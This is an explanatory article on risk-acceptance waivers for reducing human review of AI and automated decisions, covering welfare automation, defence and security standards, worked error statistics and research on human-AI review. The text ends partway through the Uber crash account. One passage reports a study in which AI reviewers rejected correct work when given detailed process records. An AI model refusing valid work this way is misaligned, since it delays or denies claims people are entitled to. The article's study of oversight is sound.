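# Risk-acceptance waivers for reducing human oversight of AI systems

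## What is a risk-acceptance waiver for AI oversight?

A risk-acceptance waiver is a record in which a named person allows an organisation to skip a safeguard that its rules would otherwise require, and accepts the remaining risk. In AI oversight, the safeguard is usually human review, in which a person examines an AI output before or after it takes effect and can change or stop it. Reviewing every output takes staff time, so organisations look for cases where they can review less. The written acceptance is supposed to ensure that someone has considered what could go wrong and will take responsibility for it.

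New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development, which pays the country's welfare benefits, is one example. At least once every 52 weeks, it must check whether people on certain benefits still qualify and receive the right amount, and software does part of this work. The ministry's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026), the disclosure statement for a law that widened this automation, describes the steps. The client sees the information on file. If the client confirms it, the software continues the payment at the current rate. If the client does not reply in time, the software suspends the payment. Staff examine a case when the client reports a change, and they look first at a few other groups, such as people who have declared no changes for three years.

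The software is fairly simple. *Modernising our processes* (2026), a Work and Income notice to clients, says it applies set criteria and is not generative AI. But the ministry's rules for approving automation also cover machine learning, so a less predictable system would go through the same steps.

Those rules form the Automated Decision-Making Standard, which appears in the New Zealand Gazette's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026). The Standard treats a decision as automated when no person is substantially involved in making it. Each automated process has a "Business Owner", the person accountable for it, who must accept any risk of bias or discrimination that the ministry could not remove, and any added risk of fraud. The ministry must publish which decisions it automates and who is accountable for them. The Standard does not require it to publish the acceptance, so outsiders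 can confirm that the duty exists but may not be able to see what a Business Owner has accepted.

### The terms, applied to the benefits office

Residual risk is the risk that remains after all planned safeguards are in place. For the yearly check, the safeguards include 20 working days' notice where practicable and a staff assessment of the files mentioned above. Even with these safeguards, some people will lose a payment they should have received because a letter was lost or nobody read their reply.

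Risk acceptance is a decision to proceed despite a stated residual risk, made by someone with the authority to do so. The risk owner, in this case the Business Owner, makes that decision and answers for the result. The risk must be stated specifically. A manager who signs a form reading "residual risk: low" has accepted very little, since nobody could later establish what the manager knew.

A waiver is written permission not to meet a requirement that would otherwise apply, so accepting a risk does not by itself waive anything. A Business Owner who accepts some leftover bias is complying with the Standard, which allows such bias only if it is accepted. By contrast, launching the system before anyone had agreed how to monitor it would breach the Standard, and only the ministry's Chief Executive can approve an exception. A risk-acceptance waiver in the full sense lifts a requirement and names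 who accepts the extra risk.

A compensating control is a substitute safeguard that an organisation adds when it reduces or removes a required one. The term comes from information security. *Compensating security control*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), requires the substitute to give "equivalent or comparable protection". If staff no longer review each suspension, an automatic search for unread replies just before the payment stops might meet that requirement. A right of appeal probably would not, because it may restore the money only after the rent was due.

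Reclassification is a finding that a system falls outside the category an oversight requirement covers, so no waiver is needed. The New Zealand Standard contains a legitimate version. If the ministry cannot sufficiently reduce bias, it must bring substantial human involvement into the process, and the decision is then no longer an automated one. However, the definition leaves room for the ministry to count nominal review as substantial involvement. Nominal review is human review that exists on paper but leaves the reviewer too little time, information or authority to change the result. For example, if an officer clicked through hundreds of suspensions a day and the ministry counted those clicks as substantial involvement, the Standard would cease to apply and no Business Owner would have to accept any risk. Nothing suggests that the ministry has done this.

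In US food benefits, the way a tool is classified determines what a state must do before using it. Under the Food and Nutrition Service's *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025), a memo to the states that run the programme, a state need only notify the federal agency when it uses a "bot" with fixed rules for permitted tasks. It must obtain approval before using AI. It must request a waiver for technology that falls outside the memo's listed uses and would carry out policy outside the regulations. Someone must therefore classify the tool before the question of a waiver arises, and a state that can fairly call its tool a bot faces much lighter scrutiny.

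An office can also stop checking without recording anything. This may expose claimants to the same errors as a waiver would, but no one has stated the risk, and there is no risk owner to question afterwards.

### Degrees of human review

An office usually adjusts how much human review a group of cases gets, rather than choosing between full review and none. These adjustments change which errors the office can still catch.

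At one end, a person approves every decision before it takes effect. Georgia's food-benefit bot fills in certain renewal applications and flags mismatches, and a caseworker then reviews the case and recertifies the household. Route Fifty's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) reported that AI tools in Michigan help read cases and flag discrepancies, while eligibility staff remain responsible for every decision. Only this arrangement can stop a one-off mistake, such as a misread payslip, before it reaches the person concerned. It works only as well as the reviewer's time and information allow. It is also poorly suited to spotting patterns, because an officer who sees forty files a day may be unable to notice that the software treats one group of claimants worse than another.

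In sampling review, people check a chosen fraction of decisions instead of all of them. This suits errors that recur, and a well-drawn sample can reveal a bias that no single file would show. Sampling misses most rare errors, however. If a fault affects one decision in a thousand, a random sample of 100 has only about a one-in-ten chance of including an instance of it. Sampling after decisions are made is also slow to reflect improvements. The US food benefits program has long used monthly samples to measure payment errors, and CBPP, a research institute that studies budget and welfare policy, notes that states typically certify households for six or twelve months. Many of the decisions behind a given year's error rate therefore predate any attempt to improve it.

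A third arrangement is live monitoring with power to stop, in which a person watches system-wide figures, such as the number of suspensions per hour, and can halt the system. Sudden, large failures are easy to spot this way, but a steady trickle of wrong decisions is harder to spot because it looks like normal operation. To prevent harm, the person also has to stop the system before its decisions take effect. New Zealand's Standard calls for something weaker, regular monitoring in proportion to the risk. When that monitoring finds a problem, the ministry may bring people back into the process, or it may let the faulty system keep making decisions and correct it "as soon as practicable", provided the Business Owner accepts all the risks in the meantime.

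At the far end, a person reviews a decision only when someone appeals it. The New Zealand rules require human decision-makers to conduct this review, with power to correct the decision and to look beyond the automated step. But the review can catch only errors that an affected person notices, understands and has the energy to contest, and it happens after the decision has taken effect. Appeals are also less likely to reveal overpayments than underpayments, because few people contest being paid too much.

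Michigan's unemployment system shows how far errors can build up before anyone checks for them. The state automated its review of unemployment cases in 2013, and within two years it had charged more than 40,000 people with misrepresentation, according to Daily Press' *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). The state's Auditor General later examined 22,000 cases marked as fraud and found no fraud in 93% of them. Checking a modest sample early on would almost certainly have exposed this error rate.

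Most real systems combine these arrangements. In New Zealand's yearly check, staff handle some files and software decides the rest, and people can appeal the outcome. A promise of "human oversight" in a record is therefore nearly meaningless unless the record also specifies the degree of review and which cases receive it.

### Where the practice comes from

The practice of formally accepting the risk that remains after safety measures is older than AI. It comes partly from system safety engineering, which finds and reduces hazards in machines such as aircraft and weapons. Under *MIL-STD-882C*, an older US Department of Defense standard, engineers tried first to design a hazard out, then to add safety devices, then warnings, and relied on procedures and training last. Human review of an AI output would count as a procedure. Under the next edition, *MIL-STD-882D System Safety*, a programme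 had to report its residual mishap risk to the appropriate authority for acceptance.

The next edition dropped the phrase "residual risk". Gill (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, a briefing for defence engineers, linked the change to a policy that someone must accept a risk before the system exposes people to it. The risk that counts at that moment is the system's current risk, which may be higher than the level the programme hopes to reach once every safeguard works. For example, if a benefits office withdraws the reviewers overseeing its AI system in July but doesn't get the replacement check running until October, paperwork that describes only the finished design will understate the risk in between.

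Gill also said that the programme manager accepts low and medium risks, a more senior executive accepts serious ones, and the head of acquisition for the military service accepts high ones. Each acceptance holds only for a given configuration and set of operating conditions, and a rise in the risk level requires a new one. That rule would be hard to apply to an AI system that its developer updates every few months. The current text of the standard does cover AI. AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a guide for defence buyers, lists autonomy and artificial intelligence among the sources of hazards that programmes must assess.

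The other source is information security. US federal agencies follow NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), under which a computer system needs an "authorization to operate" before it runs. The system's owner assembles a package containing the security and privacy plans, the assessors' findings and a schedule for fixing the weaknesses. A senior "authorizing official" then weighs the risk against the needs of the mission and approves or refuses. Under NIST's procedure, only this official can accept the risk, and the official cannot delegate that decision. Accepted weaknesses stay on file for monitoring. The authorization normally has an expiry date, but an agency may drop it if its continuous monitoring is good enough to support repeated decisions.

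An authorization to operate is an acceptance of risk, but it usually isn't a waiver, because obtaining it is a requirement rather than an exemption from one. AI oversight has borrowed the core of this arrangement, in which a senior person reads the evidence, accepts that some risk will always remain, and takes responsibility for going ahead. It is less clear whether the arrangement transfers well, because the quality of a human reviewer's attention is much harder to inspect than whether an agency has installed a given security control.

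### Three questions behind one signature

Whether a risk is tolerable, who may decide that, and who bears the harm are separate questions, although a signed acceptance can seem to settle all three. A good answer to one does not help answer the others.

A judgment that a risk is tolerable needs evidence, and a manager's willingness to sign a waiver is not evidence. The UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP09. Risk Acceptance* (2022) directs project staff to ask whether they have done everything reasonably practicable to reduce the risk, and whether the remaining risk is tolerable. It also rules out a tight project budget as a justification. For the benefits office, tolerability would depend on how many people wrongly lose payments, for how long, and how much of that a staff check would have prevented.

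The right to decide depends on rank and law. In New Zealand, the Business Owner may accept residual bias, the Chief Executive may approve exceptions, and Parliament gave the ministry its wider power to automate. Parliament did so under urgency, and Crimp reported in *Govt pushing law change to allow AI to make benefit decisions* that this meant the bill skipped the select committee stage and its public consultation. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner supported the bill's stronger safeguards but remained concerned about such a general power. The ministry judged the safeguards sufficient, and it could be wrong about that even if the law fully authorised it to decide.

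The harm, meanwhile, falls mostly on people who do not sign the acceptance. In everyday speech, accepting a risk means taking it on oneself, but NIST's *authorizing official* defines the role as taking responsibility for risk to individuals, other organisations and the nation as well as to the agency. US defence practice partly addresses this by requiring a representative of the system's users to formally concur before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. The New Zealand Standard gives benefit recipients no comparable say in individual acceptances. The ministry acknowledged that Māori are over-represented in the welfare system and that it had not consulted them on the specific proposals. It expected the automation package, together with the 2025 law on yearly checks, to save a net NZ$158 million over five years.

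In August 2026 the ministry confirmed that some recipients had lost payments even though they had sent in the information it asked for. The Otago Daily Times' *People missed out on benefit payments after second MSD error* reports that staff had not finished processing their replies before the deadline. The ministry blamed the volume of responses, while an opposition MP blamed automated decision-making, according to the same newspaper's *Another bungle over benefits*. The ministry apologised and backdated the payments. It could not say how many people had missed payments, or for how long, because it held that information only in individual client files.

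## What does the waiver record contain, and how is the accepted risk estimated?

A waiver record should show someone who was not involved which check an organisation dropped and how much harm it expected as a result. Without that estimate, nobody can tell later whether the actual harm exceeded what the signer accepted. New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development could not have made that comparison in August 2026, because it had no count of the people who had missed payments.

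None of the standards or official forms discussed below deals specifically with waiving human review, so an organisation has to build the record by combining parts of several of them. A hypothetical example shows how the parts fit together. An office uses software to decide 20,000 benefit claims a month, and caseworkers review every decision before it takes effect. The office wants them to review a random 5% instead.

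### The fields of the record

The record begins by quoting the requirement to be waived. For the invented office, that might be "caseworkers must approve every decision before a payment changes". The US military safety standard MIL-STD-882E, *System Safety* (Department of Defense, 2012), includes an optional task in which a contractor examines each waiver request for hazards that could result. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, has a looser equivalent. According to Cyberday's *6.1.3*, a software vendor's guide to the clause on treating risk, an organisation must justify each control it includes or leaves out. Leaving out a control isn't quite a waiver, since the organisation chooses its own controls, but a reader can at least see which ones are missing.

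The next entries are the version of the system and the cases it handles. Under MIL-STD-882E, the government keeps the configuration that supported each risk acceptance for the life of the system. The UK Ministry of Defence warns project staff that later modifications can invalidate an acceptance. For the invented office, the record would list the model version, its settings and the types of claim it may decide. An office that buys its model may not hear about an update, so the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment*, part of Australia's policy on AI in government, suggests using contracts to obtain that information from vendors. Agencies must also recheck their assessment after a material change in how they use a system, and removing the reviewers would seem to be such a change.

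The reason for the waiver should include a benefit someone can check. At ten minutes a review, the invented office would save about 3,170 staff hours a month. Australian agencies describe such benefits in an AI impact assessment, which they must finish before deployment. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) recommends metrics that an agency can measure once the system is running. Agencies must also outline alternatives that do not use AI. For a waiver, it would be more useful to know which other levels of review the office rejected, such as checking a fifth of decisions or continuing to check every suspension. None of the documents discussed here requires a comparison of review levels.

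The evidence entry lists the tests, the version they covered and who ran them. The Australian guidance suggests setting acceptance criteria, which are specific and verifiable conditions under which a possible harm counts as controlled. The office should write the criteria before it sees the test results, since almost any system can pass criteria written afterwards. Under NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, organisations also document the risks they will not or cannot measure. For the invented office, these might include hardship among claimants who never complain.

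The central entry is the residual risk. For the invented office, it might read "about 390 wrong decisions a month, mostly delayed or stopped payments". In the Australian tool, officials list each risk they first rated medium or high, the compensating controls they have applied or plan to apply, and how those controls change the rating. If a control never starts, a reader can then see which rating depended on it.

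MIL-STD-882E gives more guidance on whether a compensating control is strong enough. It requires programmes to verify that each safety measure is in place and works. For the most severe hazards, they should avoid relying only on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. By that test, an email telling staff to watch for odd results would not make up for the loss of 19,000 reviews a month.

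The waiver record gives the signer's name, post and source of authority. The Australian guidance separates the officer who assesses the system from the one who approves the assessment. It also suggests recording who can stop the system if harm is imminent, because that person may not be the signer.

Dissent is the part of the record that the published forms cover least well. The UK Ministry of Defence comes closest to requiring a record of it. Its teams must document specialist advice, and if they do not follow independent advice, the project's senior owner must be told. Australian officials who disagree about an initial rating must choose the higher one, which is cautious, but the record may then show only the rating and not who disagreed or why.

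Finally, the record needs an expiry date and a list of events that would end the waiver early. Australian agencies must review high-risk systems at least every 12 months, but a review date is weaker than an expiry date because the system can keep running when the review is late. The invented office might let its waiver expire after six months or when the model changes. It might also restore full review if it finds 20 or more errors in a month's sample, a threshold explained in the worked example below.

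### How MIL-STD-882E ranks a risk

Under MIL-STD-882E, a risk combines the severity of a possible mishap with its probability. Engineers first place the hazard in one of four severity categories. A catastrophic mishap could cause death, permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. A critical mishap could cause permanent partial disability, and a marginal one could cause an injury that leads to at least one lost working day. A negligible mishap causes no lost working days and a loss of less than $100,000. Engineers then choose a probability level and look up the risk in a grid. The percentages below are the standard's examples, and programmes may use others.

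| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (10% or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1% to 10%) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (0.1% to 1%) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (one in a million to 0.1%) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (below one in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

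A further level, "eliminated", applies only when the hazard no longer exists, and no amount of training or warning can earn it.

The result determines who may accept the risk. *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), a US Department of Defense instruction on engineering defence systems, sets out the same levels of authority that Gill described, from programme manager up to head of acquisition. For serious and high risks, a user representative of equivalent rank to the signer must also agree. The equivalent rank should make it easier for the representative to refuse.

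The grid is less exact than it looks, because a probability needs a denominator, such as a flight hour or the life of one item, and the choice can change the result. A fault that affects one claim in 500 is "occasional" when measured per claim but "frequent" when measured per month, because the invented office would see it about 40 times a month. Programmes must therefore document the numerical definitions they use.

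The severity scale is also a poor fit for a benefits office, because it has no category for a wrongly refused payment or for discrimination. Programmes may adapt the scale's definitions with formal approval. An office borrowing the method could use some definitions from the Australian guidance, which describes five levels of harm from discrimination, privacy breaches and loss of access to services.

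For software, MIL-STD-882E replaces probability with the software's degree of control, because engineers have little basis for estimating how often new code will fail. In a briefing on software failures, Smith lists five categories of control: autonomous, semi-autonomous, redundant fault tolerant, influential and no safety impact. Autonomous software can cause a mishap before anyone can step in, while influential software only informs a person who decides. The more control the software has, and the worse the possible mishap, the more analysis and testing the programme must do. If the programme skips work required at the most demanding level, it must record the software's contribution as a high risk, and then either pay for the work or seek formal acceptance of that risk. Smith also quotes a military handbook that requires engineers to assume the software will fail if they have no supporting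 analysis.

This approach is useful for human review because removing an approval step can move software up the scale even if its code stays the same. If caseworkers were correcting a system throughout its years of running well, an office could not reasonably argue that this record makes further testing unnecessary.

The grid and percentages above come from the 2012 edition. GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists a September 2023 update as current, and Hales has described a working group's plans to draft a successor.

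### How other frameworks treat the remaining risk

ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework leave each organisation to decide how much risk is acceptable. According to Cyberday's summary of the ISO standard, designated managers must formally approve the treatment plan and any residual risk they accept, and the organisation must keep the record. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 requirements explained*, the organisation must also compare its controls with a list in an annex to make sure it has not omitted a necessary one. An organisation could apparently meet these requirements and still accept a large risk, provided the right manager approved it.

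NIST lists four possible responses to a risk: mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting it. Its framework calls for evidence that a system's residual risk stays within the organisation's tolerance and that the system can fail safely. NIST defines residual risk as the sum of all unmitigated risks, and expects organisations to document it for the system's buyers and end users. In a benefits office, the end user is arguably the caseworker, so an office that read this narrowly could leave claimants out of its estimate, although other parts of the framework cover affected communities. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) notes that a new version of the framework is being prepared.

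The UK Ministry of Defence is stricter and requires managers to apply its tests of what is tolerable and reasonably practicable to risks both individually and in total. The total matters for waivers because ten teams could each drop a check for a risk they fairly call low, without anyone having accepted the combined risk. However, the ministry's safety committees are supposed to resist increasingly complex calculations that do not justify their time and cost.

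Australia's tool relies more on escalation. Officials rate inherent risk, the level before any new controls, in eight categories. The highest rating becomes the overall one, so a low rating for privacy risk cannot offset a high one for discrimination. If any risk is medium or higher, the agency must complete a full assessment, change the system's scope or function until the risk is low, or not proceed. A board or senior executive must also govern any system rated high.

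Because this step depends on inherent risk, an agency cannot avoid senior scrutiny by promising strong controls. Under MIL-STD-882E, the current risk determines who signs, so overestimating a control can leave the decision with someone more junior. But the Australian definition of inherent risk assumes that existing baseline controls are in place, so an office could count its caseworkers as a baseline control, rate the system low risk and later remove the caseworkers. The duty to recheck the assessment should prevent this, as long as the agency recognises the change as material.

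An earlier Australian pilot was more explicit about accepting risk. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *11. Internal review and next steps*, a governance body could accept medium risks, recommend further treatment or advise against proceeding. If a high risk remained, an agency had to consider whether outside review would help. The Digital Transformation Agency's *12. Use case review and next steps* explains the current form, which requires an overall residual risk rating but sets no level at which an agency must stop.

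### A worked example

In the invented office, the software makes 20,000 decisions a month and gets 2% of them, or 400, wrong. The example assumes that caseworkers catch 60% of the errors in the cases they review, but a real office would have to measure this rate.

| Arrangement | Errors made | Errors caught | Errors let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review, normal month | 400 | 240 | 160 |
| 5% sample, normal month | 400 | 12 | 388 |
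| Full review, error rate doubles | 800 | 480 | 320 |
| 5% sample, error rate doubles | 800 | 24 | 776 |

The 5% sample contains 1,000 decisions, about 20 of them wrong, and caseworkers catch 12 of those errors. The signer needs to know both the residual risk, which is 388 wrong decisions a month, and how many of those result from the waiver, which is 228, since full review would still miss 160. Catching those 228 through full review would take about 14 hours of staff time per error. Whether that time is justified depends on how much an error harms a claimant.

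The errors that get through rise from 0.8% of decisions, which is "occasional" on the MIL-STD-882E example scale, to 1.9%, which is "probable". If the office treated a wrongly stopped payment as a marginal harm, the risk would go from medium to serious and the decision would pass to a more senior person. If the office instead calculated the chance of at least one error per month, both arrangements would be "frequent" and the grid would show no change. Whoever chooses between the per-decision and monthly measures may therefore also be choosing who signs the waiver.

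The sample can still reveal a change. If an update doubled the error rate to 4%, the sample would contain about 24 errors instead of 12. A count of 20 or more would occur in only about one month in fifty at the normal rate, but in roughly four months out of five after the doubling, so 20 is a reasonable trigger for restoring full review. However, by the time the office had its monthly count, it would already have issued 776 wrong decisions. A weekly count would be quicker but harder to interpret, because three errors one week and six the next could easily be chance.

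The office also has to correct for the errors its reviewers miss. Finding 12 errors in 1,000 cases suggests an error rate of 1.2%, but if reviewers catch only 60% of errors, the true rate is 2%. If the reviewers grew tired and began catching only 30%, they would find six errors, and the software would seem to have improved.

### What a clean test can show

The office might support its waiver with a test in which reviewers check 3,000 randomly chosen decisions and find no serious errors. The true rate of serious errors could still be about 0.1%, because at that rate a test of 3,000 decisions would find none about 5% of the time (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05). Any higher rate would make this result less likely, so statisticians call 0.1% the upper bound at 95% confidence. When a test finds no errors, dividing three by the number of cases checked gives approximately this bound. In an office that makes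 20,000 decisions a month, a rate of 0.1% would mean about 20 serious errors a month.

That figure assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they miss 40%, the bound rises to about 0.17%, or 33 a month. These are upper limits, and the true number may be zero. But the test cannot rule out error rates this high, so the signer should be willing to accept them.

Ruling out rare errors requires much larger tests. To show with the same confidence that the software makes fewer than one serious error a month, the office would need about 60,000 cases without a serious error. That would take three months, with reviewers checking every case and missing nothing. To reach the "improbable" level in MIL-STD-882E, it would need about three million such cases, which is more than twelve years of its decisions. The office therefore cannot rely on testing alone for rare and severe harms. It also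 needs a safeguard in the design, such as a hard limit that prevents the software from cutting off a claimant's last payment.

The calculation also holds only if the test cases resemble the live ones. A clean run on last year's claims is weak evidence about a new type of benefit. The result also doesn't automatically apply to an updated model, which may fail on cases that the old one handled well.

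### What an average hides

An overall error rate of 2% can hide a much higher rate for some people. Suppose that 1,000 of the invented office's monthly claims include handwritten documents, and that half of the 400 errors fall on them. One in five of those claimants gets a wrong decision, against about one in a hundred of everyone else. The sample still contains the expected 12 or so errors, so the office would notice the problem only if it counted handwritten claims separately. It would then find that about six of the errors came from the 30 or so handwritten claims in the sample.

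A test that finds no serious errors can mislead in the same way. A random test of 3,000 cases would include only about 150 handwritten claims. Even if none of those had a serious error, the rate of serious error for handwritten claims could still be about 2%, which is 20 times the bound for claims as a whole. The office could deliberately test more handwritten claims, but it would first have to suspect that they were different.

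AI systems can work less well for some groups than for others. The Digital Transformation Agency cites an algorithm that was less likely to refer Black patients for extra care than equally healthy white patients, and a cancer detection system that showed bias towards lighter skin. It recommends comparing outcomes across groups, and consulting the people affected because metrics can miss problems. The comparison requires data on who belongs to each group, so an office that doesn't record which claimants have a disability can't calculate an error rate for them.

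Averages also give every error equal weight, so a small underpayment counts the same as the loss of a month's rent. If the software misreads the same document every month, the 388 errors may fall largely on the same few hundred people, who will be harmed much more by the spring than a monthly count would show. The residual-risk entry should therefore estimate how many decisions will be wrong, how many people the errors will affect, how badly, and for how long.

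## When is reducing human review justified?

The worked example assumed that caseworkers catch 60% of the errors they see and never turn a correct decision into a wrong one. Real reviewers may do worse on both counts, and the strongest argument for a waiver starts from that possibility. A review that catches almost no errors barely protects claimants, but it still takes staff time and delays payments. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) argue in *AI and Human Oversight* that oversight should increase with risk, but even they accept that review can slow urgent decisions, such as those in emergency medicine.

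Review can also make results worse. If the invented office's caseworkers wrongly changed just over 1.2% of the correct decisions, they would introduce as many errors as the 240 they catch each month. Managers might not notice, because the office would probably record every change as a correction.

Another argument for an open waiver is that it is more honest than a nominal review, which implies that someone checked each case. If a doctor signs off an insurer's denials in bulk, patients may not appeal because they assume the doctor read their files. An open waiver would require the insurer to admit that nobody reads the files and to name the person who accepted that. This is a good reason not to keep a nominal review, but it doesn't settle whether the insurer should drop the review or fix it.

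### Green's argument

The best-known critique of human oversight, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021), examines 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals. Some restrict only fully automated decisions. Others require an official to have discretion over the final decision. The strictest call for "meaningful" oversight, in which the official can overrule the software, understands how it works and considers other information.

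Green argues that people cannot reliably provide the oversight that any of these policies require. An agency can get around a ban on fully automated decisions by adding a nominal reviewer. Officials with real discretion often use it badly. In several US jurisdictions, judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Officials can also trust software too much. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

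Green also argues that oversight policies let agencies adopt algorithms they would otherwise struggle to defend, because a human check seems to deal with the algorithms' flaws. Green's main example is a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court, which let judges consider scores from COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld the sentence in that case because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular, because courts have no reason to use the scores if they never change a sentence, and if they do, the court's worries about errors and bias still apply.

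Green rejects simply removing human reviewers. Under Green's proposal, an agency would first have to justify its use of the algorithm in writing and show evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the system without approval. Software could make decisions largely or entirely alone only if it was trustworthy and the decisions needed little discretion. Green says too much human involvement could make decisions worse in those cases.

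An agency could cite Green to support a waiver for a narrow class of routine decisions. It could not use Green's argument to keep a system that it had justified only by saying that people review its decisions, because if that review is ineffective, the agency has no justification for either the review or the system.

The case for reducing human review depends largely on how widely reviewers fail across settings. Green acknowledges at least one exception, a study in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a screening tool's errors.

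### Experiments on people working with AI

One common explanation for poor review is automation bias, a tendency to defer to an automated system and check its work less carefully. It leads to two kinds of error. A caseworker might approve a suspension even though a payslip on file contradicts it, or might miss a problem because the software did not flag it.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people, AI and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes an automated version that keeps adding new studies. AI agents gathered 1,955 results for it from 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text, images or code.

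Both analyses use Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average performance divided by the typical spread of scores. A value of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, against person alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

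On average, AI helped people, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The most relevant case for a waiver is when the AI is better than the person. In the 2024 analysis, the combination fell 0.54 below the AI alone in that case. When the person was better, the combination beat both by 0.46.

In one set of experiments in the 2024 analysis, the AI was 73% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, while people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI. The AI was also 73% accurate at classifying photographs of birds, but people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the software. If that is right, giving reviewers the final say will reduce accuracy more often as AI systems improve.

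A particular office cannot decide what to do from these averages alone. Results varied widely between experiments, and nearly all of that variation reflected real differences rather than chance. Researchers also chose which tasks to study, and few offices work under laboratory conditions. A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy might still be worth keeping if they catch rare but serious mistakes, such as one that would leave someone homeless.

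The 2026 analysis has other limits. Only 171 of its results come from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and the researchers checked just 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process. They also included only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to publish, so many of the experiments probably tested weaker models than those now in use.

An organisation considering replacing its human reviewers with a second AI system needs to test that system too. Across 4,551 judgments on compliance tasks, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that detailed records of how a piece of work was done led some AI reviewers to reject correct work, but did not make AI reviewers miss errors. In a benefits office, an AI reviewer with this fault could delay or refuse valid claims, and a test that only counted missed errors would not reveal the fault.

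### Fixing the review or removing it

Poor review may be a reason for improving review rather than reducing it. A caseworker with thirty seconds per file will miss errors that the same person would catch in ten minutes. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes research in which people over-relied on an AI less when they made their own decision before seeing its recommendation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends including known errors in reviewers' training and ensuring that overruling the system does not harm reviewers' careers when managers count the cases they finish.

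Explaining the AI's output is a less certain remedy. The 2024 meta-analysis found that explanations made no significant difference, while the 2026 one associated them with larger gains over people working alone. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task unaided. In a benefits office, showing reviewers the exact payslip line behind a decision would probably help more than giving them a paragraph of reasoning.

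Dividing the work between people and AI may be more promising than having a person recheck all of it. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, although this analysis was exploratory and cannot establish cause. An office could have software calculate payments while caseworkers assess whether a claimant had a good reason for missing a deadline.

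Green accepts that such changes could improve oversight but doubts that they can fully fix it. Training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. And if an agency adopts software because it outperforms staff, those same staff must then find its errors. This objection is strongest for pure prediction tasks and weaker where caseworkers know something the software doesn't, such as what a claimant said on the phone.

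Reviewers also do useful things that accuracy scores don't measure. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Under this framework, a person can contribute by detecting errors or by taking over when the system fails. The paper also distinguishes checking single outputs in real time from watching for patterns that call for a redesign. A caseworker who misses most individual errors may still notice that a new form confuses the software, explain a decision to someone who wants to appeal it, or stop a faulty batch before payments change.

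This is a strong argument for keeping experienced people involved with the system, but it doesn't show that they must review every case. An office could assign these jobs to a small team. The danger is that the office will remove the reviewers without realising they were doing these jobs.

A trial could help an office choose between removing human review and improving it. The office would randomly assign similar cases to software alone, software with the current review, or software with an improved review that gives caseworkers more time and asks for their own view first. A separate team would determine the correct decision in each case. The office would then count the errors that reviewers fixed and the errors they introduced, and record how severe each one was.

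If the improved review does better than software alone but the current one does not, the office has a reason to fix its review, provided the gain is worth the cost. If even well-supported caseworkers add nothing, the case for removing their review is much stronger. A short trial may not include a fault, so the office should also check how it discovered past ones. If caseworkers were usually the first to report them, it needs another way to detect faults.

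Counting how often reviewers overrule the software is a poor substitute for such a trial. A caseworker who agrees with 99% of decisions may be checking good software carefully or clicking through without reading. Some of the guidance Green surveyed treats very frequent agreement as a sign that a decision is really automated, but a manager who acted on this might push staff to change correct decisions. Adding made-up cases with known errors to the reviewers' queue would show whether they are paying attention, without putting any real claimant at risk.

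### What happened when vehicle developers removed people

Developers of self-driving vehicles face a similar choice with higher stakes. They usually begin with a trained person who can take control, and later decide whether the vehicle can run without one. The three cases below show different ways of making that decision, though no formal waiver is known in any of them.

Uber's self-driving unit originally tested its cars with two people in each. One sat behind the wheel, ready to take over, while the other used a laptop to monitor the route and log unusual events. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to the driver. It said that a new tablet had made logging simpler and that the change allowed it to run more test vehicles. On March 18, 2018, one of its cars struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

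The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport crashes, found that the operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for nearly a third of the trip and looked up about one second before the impact. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid or soften the collision.

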